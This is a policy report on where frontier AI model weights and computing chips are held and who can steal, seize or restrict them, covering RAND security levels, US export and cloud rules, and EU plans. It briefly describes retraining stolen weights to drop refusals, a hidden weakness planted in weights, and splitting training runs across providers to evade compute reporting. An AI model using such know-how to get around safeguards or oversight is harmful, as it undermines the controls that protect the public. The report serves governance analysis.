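A future order might also be easier to aim at foreigners. During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order, according to HSF Kramer. In June, American companies and federal agencies lost the models along with everyone else, which gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic can separate users by nationality next time, Americans could keep their service while Europeans lose theirs, and Washington would face much less pressure to end the restriction.

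## Where model weights are stored, and who can steal, seize or block them

Like some other AI companies, Anthropic keeps the weights of its best models to itself. OpenAI, for example, has said it offers its most capable models through an API so that the weights stay under its control, VentureBeat reported. In a dispute over a hosted model, the American company therefore also has an interest in protecting its weights, possibly from France.

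### Why weights are unlike health records

The weights of a frontier model fill a few terabytes and contain nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (RAND 2024). A thief who has the weights needs only hardware, which costs very little per answer, and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which may be possible to work out from the weights.

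A stolen model, like a stolen health record, cannot be taken back. It also works as well for the thief as for its developer. The developer cannot monitor how people use the stolen copy, block accounts or switch it off, and the thief can retrain it to answer requests the developer trained it to refuse.

Besides weights, developers have secret methods and know-how, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers. This knowledge is in source code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can sometimes give it away in a short conversation. Weights are easier to protect because they are files that a company can count and restrict access to.

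### Five ways a model can reach another country

Google both develops Gemini and runs it in its own European data centres. The weights cross a border but stay inside the company.

Most other developers rent machines. Many European customers use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's data centres, including those in Frankfurt and Paris. According to Amazon's documentation, its Bedrock service keeps a separate account for each developer in each region and copies the developer's model into it. The developer cannot log in to that account, so Anthropic relies on Amazon to guard its weights.

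A developer can also license its models to a company from the host country. In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) and SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees that they planned to launch in 2026. It would run on Delos Cloud, SAP's subsidiary for Microsoft technology, which SAP intended to expand to 4,000 graphics processors for AI. If the models run on Delos's processors, the weights must be stored there too. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement who would hold the keys, or what would happen if the US government restricted the models. A German ministry should probably ask both questions before relying on the service.

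Some developers let customers run a copy of a model on their own servers. Mistral licenses closed models this way, and Google sells an offline version of Gemini. Governments with secret networks want this most. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and the French armed forces have an agreement to use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. In both cases the developer's state is also the host state, so the two cannot disagree. Google, however, also sells its offline system to foreign governments.

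Running an open-weight model requires no agreement with the developer beyond the licence terms. A hospital can download Kimi K3 and run it if it can find enough hardware. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom rents out capacity for large models in Munich. *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the federal digital ministry awarded a contract worth up to €250 million for its own sovereign AI cloud in May 2026. German plans are still changing, though. *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* (Gerke, 2026) reported that Germany had withdrawn from a framework contract with Mistral and SAP.

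### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed a scale in 2024 so that companies and governments could discuss how well a developer protects its weights. Each level corresponds to the attackers a system can probably stop and includes the security measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and professionals who attack at random | multifactor login, access logs |
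| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | most routine operations by leading state hackers | confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | storage on a completely isolated network |

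RAND considered SL5 impossible to reach in 2024, especially for a model that answers customers, because such a model needs an outside connection. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the weights could be secure only if a developer cut access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Companies have built parts of RAND's scale of security levels into their own policies. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended security levels aligned with RAND's. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its strongest model, including limits on how much data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The standard was meant to stop criminals and most insiders, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop a determined state. The EU's voluntary code of practice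 for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to protect unreleased weights against outside criminals and insiders, and to keep a register of where the weights are stored.

These promises cover a developer's own systems, where daily practice was once much looser. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but expected the weights to move increasingly to data centres. A developer that has only recently moved its weights off laptops is understandably reluctant to send them to a hospital.

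### Why each extra site adds exposure

According to RAND, thorough security at the main site does not help if a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose ten well-guarded sites each have a 1 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, and that their risks are independent. The chance that at least one site loses them is about 9.6 percent. If one of the ten is instead a hospital basement with a 10 percent chance, the total rises to almost 18 percent, and the basement adds about as much risk as the other nine sites together. Real sites share software, so one flaw could open several of them.

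Adding another operator creates different risks from adding another building, because more administrators can log in, more suppliers deliver software and parts, and a foreign intelligence service has more people to bribe or threaten. A developer can screen its own staff, but it usually has to trust what a partner says about the partner's staff.

Distance also weakens one of the better defences against weight theft, a cap on how fast data can leave a site. Weights are far larger than answers, so at one megabyte per second a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to leave, while the same connection could carry about 250 ordinary text answers every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful, and others thought they would not work without hurting legitimate users. When a model runs on a customer's own servers, the customer controls the connection, and an employee could bypass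 it by copying the weights to a portable disk.

The two early leaks that RAND cites support this, since neither required anyone to break into the developer's data centre. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week a copy was circulating online. In January 2024 a version of a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

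### American export rules on weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where model weights could go. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the weights of a closed model anywhere in the world if the model was trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones. Licensing those closed models would have achieved little, because anyone could download a better open model for free.

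The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempted companies headquartered in the United States or a list of close allies from needing a licence, as long as they kept the weights in a facility that met certain security conditions. The list included France but not Poland. Amazon could therefore have stored an American model in Warsaw without a licence, but a Polish cloud company storing it there would have needed one. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad on controlled chips, and fine-tuned versions of them. If Mistral had trained a large enough closed model in France on Nvidia's chips, it would have needed American permission to install it in a Polish ministry.

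None of this took effect in practice. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced on 13 May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. Companies would have had to comply with most of it two days later, though they had until January 2026 to meet the conditions on storing weights, according to BIS (2025).

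The text remained in the regulations for another year and a half, until a new rule, mostly about remote access to chips, formally removed it on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the government had never enforced the old rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the special export category for weights no longer exists.

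An American developer can therefore probably send its weights to a French partner today without a licence, although older restrictions on embargoed countries and military users still apply. But Commerce can require a licence for one company's model by letter, as it did in June, and its legal position would be stronger for a copy of the weights than for remote use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the department has long treated sending software code abroad as an export. Weights are not exactly code, which is also a problem for CADA, but sending them abroad is a similar kind of transfer.

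### Seizure and inspection by the host state

A French judge could send officers to a Paris data centre to seize the weights of an American model, but they would probably find encrypted disks. The key may be in the United States, and the local technicians may have no way to obtain it. The running machines hold the weights in readable form, but extracting them takes skill and access, and confidential computing makes it harder.

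Seizure is much more practical when a local company runs the whole operation. A French operator that holds both the weights and the keys can comply with a French order within hours. The operator's independence appeals to a French ministry, but it also gives the American developer a reason to worry.

A regulator can learn a good deal about a model by asking it questions, without having a copy of its weights. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to any general-purpose model on the EU market through an API or other technical means, including access to its source code, wherever the developer stores the weights.

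No state has publicly seized a frontier model. The nearest European parallel is the Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. In September 2025 the government invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods because it feared the owner would move know-how and production to China. Its order let the economy minister block or reverse the company's decisions. China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November.

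That case suggests that a friendly, law-abiding state may take control of a foreign-owned company when it thinks the stakes are high enough. It also suggests that the state may gain little. A government that seized a model would have one version, no updates and a hostile supplier, and the supplier's home government could retaliate by restricting access to chips or cloud services.

### The five arrangements compared

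In the table, the first four rows assume a closed American model in Europe.

| Arrangement | Theft | Seizure or inspection by the host state | Ban by the developer's state | Withdrawal by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | one more site to guard | state can enter, but the keys may be abroad | service stops | service stops |
| American cloud's local region | also depends on the cloud company | same, and the state can press the cloud's local subsidiary | service stops, as in June | service stops, perhaps after notice |
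| Licensed local operator | also depends on the operator's staff | easy if the operator holds weights and keys | may run on, at the risk of American penalties | may run on if the operator holds the keys, but faces a lawsuit |
| Customer's own servers | hard for the developer to notice | easy if the customer is the state | a disconnected copy runs on without new versions | runs on until the licence or key expires |
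| Open weights | nothing left to steal | nothing to gain | existing copies run on | impossible for released versions |

With each row, the hospital is safer but has to do more of the work itself, and the developer's weights are harder to keep secret. Open weights, in the last row, are not secret.

### Open weights as a route to independence

Customers that fear being cut off have a very strong reason to choose open weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on open models, but only if they target something other than the published weights. A government that wanted to stop the Lyon hospital from running Kimi K3 would have to deprive the hospital of chips or persuade France to forbid the model's use there.

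The hospital still depends on whoever releases the next version. Moonshot AI could keep its next model closed, or Beijing could tell it to. American rules could change too. The Business Software Alliance, an American trade group, presumably saw some risk of this, since on 2 December 2026 it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

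The lag behind closed models matters little for work such as summarising a patient's notes, which an open model from four months ago can do well. It matters more for an agency that defends hospitals against hackers, because the attackers may be using something newer. The models most useful for cyber defence are also the ones Washington guards most closely, so a host state will usually find it easiest to get a copy of a model it does not badly need.

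### Proposed compromises

**Delayed copies.** A developer could give its weights to a trusted foreign operator once open models had caught up, when a theft would do little harm. The Biden rule exempted weaker closed models for a similar reason. But by then the hospital could download an open model that was about as good, so the copy would be valuable mainly to customers that had built their software around the developer's model.

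Software buyers sometimes use escrow, in which a third party keeps a supplier's source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. A European body could hold an encrypted copy of a model's weights on similar terms. This could keep the model available if its developer went bankrupt or withdrew it for commercial reasons, as long as the body also had enough hardware and engineers to run it.

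Key escrow offers poor protection against an American ban. If the developer has to agree to release the key, an American order can forbid it to agree. The key could instead be split into three shares, for the developer, a French authority and a neutral party, any two of which could decrypt the weights. The French authority and the neutral party could then act without the developer, but American officials would see this from the start and could refuse to let the weights leave on those terms. Escrow also conflicts with the strictest security advice, RAND's SL5, which rules out any alternative way of recovering the keys. The escrow agent would be an additional target for attackers, and a very attractive one.

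**Sealed hardware.** RAND recommended developing devices modelled on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes in which banks keep their encryption keys. The hospital would own a box that decrypts the weights only inside itself and outputs nothing but answers. If the seal held, neither a thief nor a French judge could copy the model, and the hospital's prompts would stay in the building.

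The seal might not hold against a state that has the box in its own laboratory for months. Even if it did, the question of who controls the key would remain. A box that needs the developer's permission every day would stop within a day of a ban, while a stolen box that never needs permission would work until it broke. The two sides could compromise on a key that lasts eighteen months without renewal. That would give the hospital time for a move as slow as the Health Data Hub's, but the American government would have to accept that its next order might take a year and a half to have any effect there.

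## Who owns AI computing capacity, and what governments can do with it

Model weights are useless without chips to run them. A government that has lost track of a model's copies may still be able to find the machines that run it, and researchers who study "compute governance" propose that regulators start with those machines. Sovereign clouds could make this easier or harder, depending partly on who owns the chips and the data centres.

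### Why chips are easier to regulate than software

Developing an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms can be copied almost for free, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power has four properties that help regulators. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell or rent a chip. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and the hours they run. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies dominating key stages of chip production.

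AI computing capacity also comes from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

Governments could use these properties to see who is building large models, steer chips towards uses they favour, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss some drastic tools, such as an international register of AI chips, physical limits on connecting many chips together, and a requirement that several parties agree before a large training run starts. They disagree about which of these, if any, would be desirable.

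Sastry and colleagues also list the main objections. Monitoring could expose trade secrets and give regulators too much power. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and a small specialised model could be dangerous without much computing. Restrictions also give other countries a reason to build their own chips. Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale computing alone, so the Lyon hospital could summarise its patients' notes without regulators monitoring its chips.

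Excludability is probably the weakest of the four properties, because a customer who cannot buy chips can rent them in another country. The company renting out the chips then has to refuse the customer.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving companies that rent out computing power duties similar to those of banks, which have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Providers would protect the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, check what those customers report to regulators, and sometimes cut them off.

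Much of this needs no new technology. Providers already know who pays, which machines each customer rents and for how long. So few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model that a provider could investigate each one properly, including who ultimately owns the company. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that many already collect technical data on how customers use the machines, mainly to improve their services.

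Cloud providers cannot currently check what data went into a customer's model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such things without showing their code, but Heim and colleagues say this needs further research.

The proposal works worst where the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, as Amazon and Anthropic do. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases and want more outside scrutiny, including protection for whistleblowers. These companies also train many of the most capable models, so the proposal is weakest for many of the models regulators most want to monitor.

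### How long 10,000 chips take to reach the EU threshold

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type that many clouds offer, and trains a model using 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the AI Act's threshold. Each chip can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 34 percent of that speed.

Time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × top speed × utilisation)

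Time = 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.34) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days

Heim and colleagues estimate more cautiously that a larger run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 60,000 such chips 90 days at the same utilisation. Scaled down to this example, that is 54 days, which is longer because they implicitly assume a slower chip. A month or two is therefore a reasonable estimate for H100s. A chip 2.5 times as fast would need less than two weeks.

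The provider's billing system would show that one customer had 10,000 chips on a fast shared network for the whole period. Its monitoring would probably show fairly constant activity, regular data exchanges between the chips and little internet traffic. A service that answers users' questions has much more internet traffic. The provider could therefore make a good guess that this was a training run and calculate an upper limit on its size without reading any of the customer's data.

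Telling workloads apart automatically is harder. In one experiment, software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy from technical measurements alone. But the researchers ran most of the test workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial cloud would have, and a 5 percent error rate could lead to many innocent customers being reported.

A customer could also hide the total by training for 17 days with one provider, then copying the half-trained model to another and training there for 17 more. Neither provider would see 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer could compute as well as how much it has computed. Under such a rule, a customer with ten thousand chips would attract attention on the first day.

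### What became law and what governments dropped

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI adopted part of this idea. Owners had to report the location of any computing cluster that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. The order also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models.

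The Commerce Department proposed the detailed rules on 29 January 2024. Cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of all foreign customers and require their resellers abroad to do the same. According to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, providers would have had fifteen days to report a large training run, including its computing power, its dates and the measures protecting the model weights. The department could also have told them to block particular customers, or all customers from a country.

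President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but the proposal kept part of its legal basis. It also implemented a 2021 order on foreign cyberattacks, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). Even so, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists it as proposed and not enacted. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration also abandoned, had included a warning to cloud providers about training large closed models for customers with parent companies in certain countries.

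A rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) brought back customer checks as a condition for selling chips. Exporters who want to use a particular kind of licence for China must show that the final recipient will screen its customers rigorously, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Shipments of a chip to China also may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers.

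A broader rule followed on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million points of "total processing performance".

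A chip's points are roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 points, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At the utilisation assumed above, 750 chips would need about fifteen months to reach the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The American rule covers much smaller customers than the AI Act's threshold, but only if they belong to a company from one of the listed countries, so a French or American developer could rent 100,000 chips without triggering it.

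Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule adds together sites that work as one system, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer between them.

The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would be far weaker than the 2024 proposal because a provider could stay silent to keep a profitable customer.

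Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of knowing that it will. The EU doesn't require cloud providers to report on this threshold, so regulators depend on the developer's own figures. A cloud provider's records would be the obvious way to check them.

### Territory, owner and chipmaker

To use any of these tools, a government needs power over the computing capacity. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a 2025 paper by Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, measures that power at three levels: where the capacity is located, who owns it and who makes its chips.

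The three researchers studied nine public cloud companies with a combined share of about 70 percent of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three are European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). They listed each company's "cloud regions" (clusters of large connected data centres) and recorded which AI chips customers could rent in each region.

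ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips, and that these were in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had only chips suited to inference. The EU had 27 regions with AI chips, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

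On territory alone, the EU is level with the United States, but this measure counts a cloud region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. *The geography of AI compute*, an article on the OECD's website about an earlier version of the method, says that version shows which chips are available in a place but not how many. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, which probably gives a better idea of the difference between the two.

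Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres on their own territory run by a domestic company. The sample of nine companies leaves out smaller local providers, such as the Health Data Hub's new host, Scaleway, so it makes some countries look more dependent than they are. At the third layer, most of the chips came from Nvidia, and most of those were made in Taiwan.

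Other data suggest that American ownership is concentrated in the biggest projects. In Richardson and colleagues' sample, American companies ran 18 percent of the projects but accounted for 48 percent of the value. Among projects described as AI projects, they ran 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. Chinese companies ran 8 percent of all projects and 5 percent by value, though the researchers think this is an underestimate because less information about China is public.

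Projects worth 36 percent of the total have no identified operator. Excluding them raises the American share to about three quarters. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building, and investment is only a rough measure of computing power.

The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 percent of global cloud computing exports. That figure includes services such as office software, so it measures how much other countries rely on American companies in general, not where AI chips are located.

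### Which state can act at each layer

| Layer | Who has power | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | the state where the data centre stands | inspect or seize machines, refuse building permits, apply its own data law | the operator may keep the keys and the expertise abroad |
| Owner | the state of the provider's parent company | order access to data, stop a service, or require customer checks | covers only its own companies |
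| Chips | mainly the United States, also Taiwan and the Netherlands | refuse or attach conditions to sales of chips and chipmaking machines | weaker control over chips already sold |

The last limit is smaller than it used to be. The November rule applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has, including to companies that had no part in the original sale. OVHcloud, a French company, might therefore need Washington's permission to rent more than about 750 H100s in a French data centre to a Chinese company, even if French law allowed it.

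The older rules on buying chips also depend less on location than on nationality. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs an American licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. The November rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials feared that companies there would pass chips on to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. American cloud companies can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than Malaysian ones can, which puts a government that wants its own sovereign cloud at a disadvantage.

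Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the money, land and energy for very large data centres, but they need American chips, so Washington can demand a lot in return. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each can buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if it meets strict security and reporting requirements. The Saudi government has power over Humain and its buildings, but it still has to accept American conditions on how Humain runs them.

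### Checking where chips are

Conditions on sales are only useful if officials can check whether buyers follow them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the answer arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer. A chip in Shanghai therefore could not pass for one in Singapore if the check required a fast enough answer.

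Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 that estimates where its chips are, but buyers may not trust it. China's internet regulator had summoned the company that July over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips had them. A European government might also hesitate to put chips that send data to an American company in a defence ministry.

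Location checks would not detect rented access. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The chips could have been at their declared location the whole time. Detecting such a sale requires records of who is using the chips, so location checks and usage records work much better together.

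### Europe's share of the market

European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the Commission's CADA proposal. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70 percent. These figures cover cloud services in general, and Europe's position in AI computing may well be weaker because the large American companies have spent so much more on chips.

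Under CADA, the Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, which would require growth of about 25 percent a year over five years or 17 percent over seven. The target counts capacity in Europe regardless of who owns it, so a new Amazon data centre near Frankfurt would presumably count. The EU could therefore meet its target and still leave American companies with 70 percent of the market, although European regulators would have more data centres on their territory.

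The EU also plans to help pay for AI gigafactories, data centres large enough to train frontier models. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four of them, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. These do not commit anyone to build, and a year later the Commission still described deployment as ongoing.

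A gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as H100s could reach the AI Act's training-compute threshold in about three and a half days, and ten times that amount in just over a month. One site would be enough for a serious training run. But some American developers already have clusters at least that large, and several European developers would probably have to share the site, so it would not put Europe ahead. The chips would presumably come from Nvidia or another American company, so Europe would still depend on American chips.

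### The cost of replacing American providers

Estimates of what it would cost Europe to replace American technology differ widely. A 2025 report on the "EuroStack" proposed spending about €300 billion over ten years on European alternatives, from chips to software. Supporters of European digital independence wrote the report, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published it. Chamber of Progress, an American lobby group funded by technology companies, put the cost at about €5 trillion.

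The second figure is nearly seventeen times the first, presumably because it covers reproducing everything Europe buys from American companies, while the first covers only helping European companies offer alternatives. Each estimate also favors the interests of the people who paid for it, so neither is a good guide for a budget.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives no total for CADA. The Commission expects most costs, such as adapting systems and learning the new rules, to be one-off, and benefits, such as cheaper joint purchasing, to continue. This is plausible for administrative costs but less certain for prices, because a public body using a more expensive European service would pay the extra every year.

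Actual moves are probably better evidence of what switching costs. The Health Data Hub expects to run its old and new platforms side by side for twelve to eighteen months, and Scaleway's offer was among the cheapest it received. One project is weak evidence about the whole public sector, but here the move seems to cost more than the new service.

Replacing the models is a separate problem. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, a gap most public services could tolerate. But some of the strongest open models, including Kimi K3, come from Chinese companies, so a ministry that adopted one would avoid American control over the service but rely on a Chinese company for the next version. Mistral's models are European but have generally trailed the American and Chinese leaders. A ministry can limit the risk of using a Chinese model by running it on its own machines and testing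 it carefully, although tests may miss a weakness deliberately hidden in the weights.

### Would sovereign clouds help regulate AI?

Supporters can argue that sovereign clouds give more governments a way to control AI computing. Amazon's behaviour around the world depends heavily on American law, and the United States never adopted its own proposal for customer checks. If a French company runs the machines, French authorities can require it to identify large customers or stop hosting a dangerous model, without waiting for Washington. Other countries may also accept monitoring more easily if their own regulators keep the records. Heim and colleagues expect foreign governments to distrust a scheme run through American providers, partly because American intelligence agencies can already order those providers to hand over data.

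Governments have little leverage through domestic providers, though. Domestic companies ran only 11 percent of Richardson and colleagues' sample by value, and European cloud providers have 15 percent of the European market. The leading American developers train their models mostly on their own machines or those of large American clouds, so a French reporting rule for French providers would rarely cover a frontier training run.

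Sovereign clouds would let regulators see more of how people use models. If the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) leads thousands of public bodies to buy from European clouds, those clouds will run a lot of inference for hospitals, courts and ministries. A regulator that discovered a serious flaw in a widely used open model could then order the clouds to withdraw it. Compute governance has mostly focused on training, so oversight of inference is probably the more useful contribution sovereign clouds could make.

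Local providers may also be better at vetting customers. A French provider, for example, may find it easier to tell whether a French customer is a real company, who owns it and whether it has a good reason to train a huge model. But local providers also have a commercial reason not to check, and a small one may find it especially hard to turn away a customer who wants 10,000 chips. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are right, being close to the customer's region did not help in that case.

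The main argument against sovereign clouds is that they spread information about customers across more providers. A handful of large companies can recognise a suspicious customer more easily than fifty small ones can, and a customer could avoid detection by splitting a training run between just two providers that do not share information. Europe could reduce this problem with a common rule requiring every provider to report large customers to one EU office. That rule could also cover American clouds in Europe, so ownership matters less than it first seems.

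Sovereign clouds may also widen existing differences between the EU's and the United States' rules. The EU counts the operations used in training because it is concerned with dangerous models, while the United States, concerned with China, now counts computing power rented to companies from particular countries. Sovereign clouds did not cause this difference, which arose while American companies still dominated the market.

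Customers can also move between countries. The World Bank describes computing power as highly tradable across borders, and the November rule targets a trade in remote access that arose because Chinese companies could rent abroad what they could not buy. A strict French provider might therefore lose a developer to a lenient one elsewhere. But developers' choices are limited, since only 24 countries in Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's study had chips suitable for training, and few sites anywhere can offer 10,000 of them at once. The Lyon hospital would also have less freedom to move, because CADA would tie many public bodies to approved providers.

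The technology behind a sovereign cloud also affects how well its use can be monitored. Confidential computing hides a customer's prompts from the operator but not the number of chips the customer rents or the hours it uses them, so it barely affects the kind of monitoring that Heim and colleagues propose. With a disconnected system on the customer's own premises, no provider keeps records. This hardly matters for a hospital with a few dozen chips, but if a ministry or company bought thousands of chips and ran them offline, outsiders could detect them only through its purchases and electricity bills.
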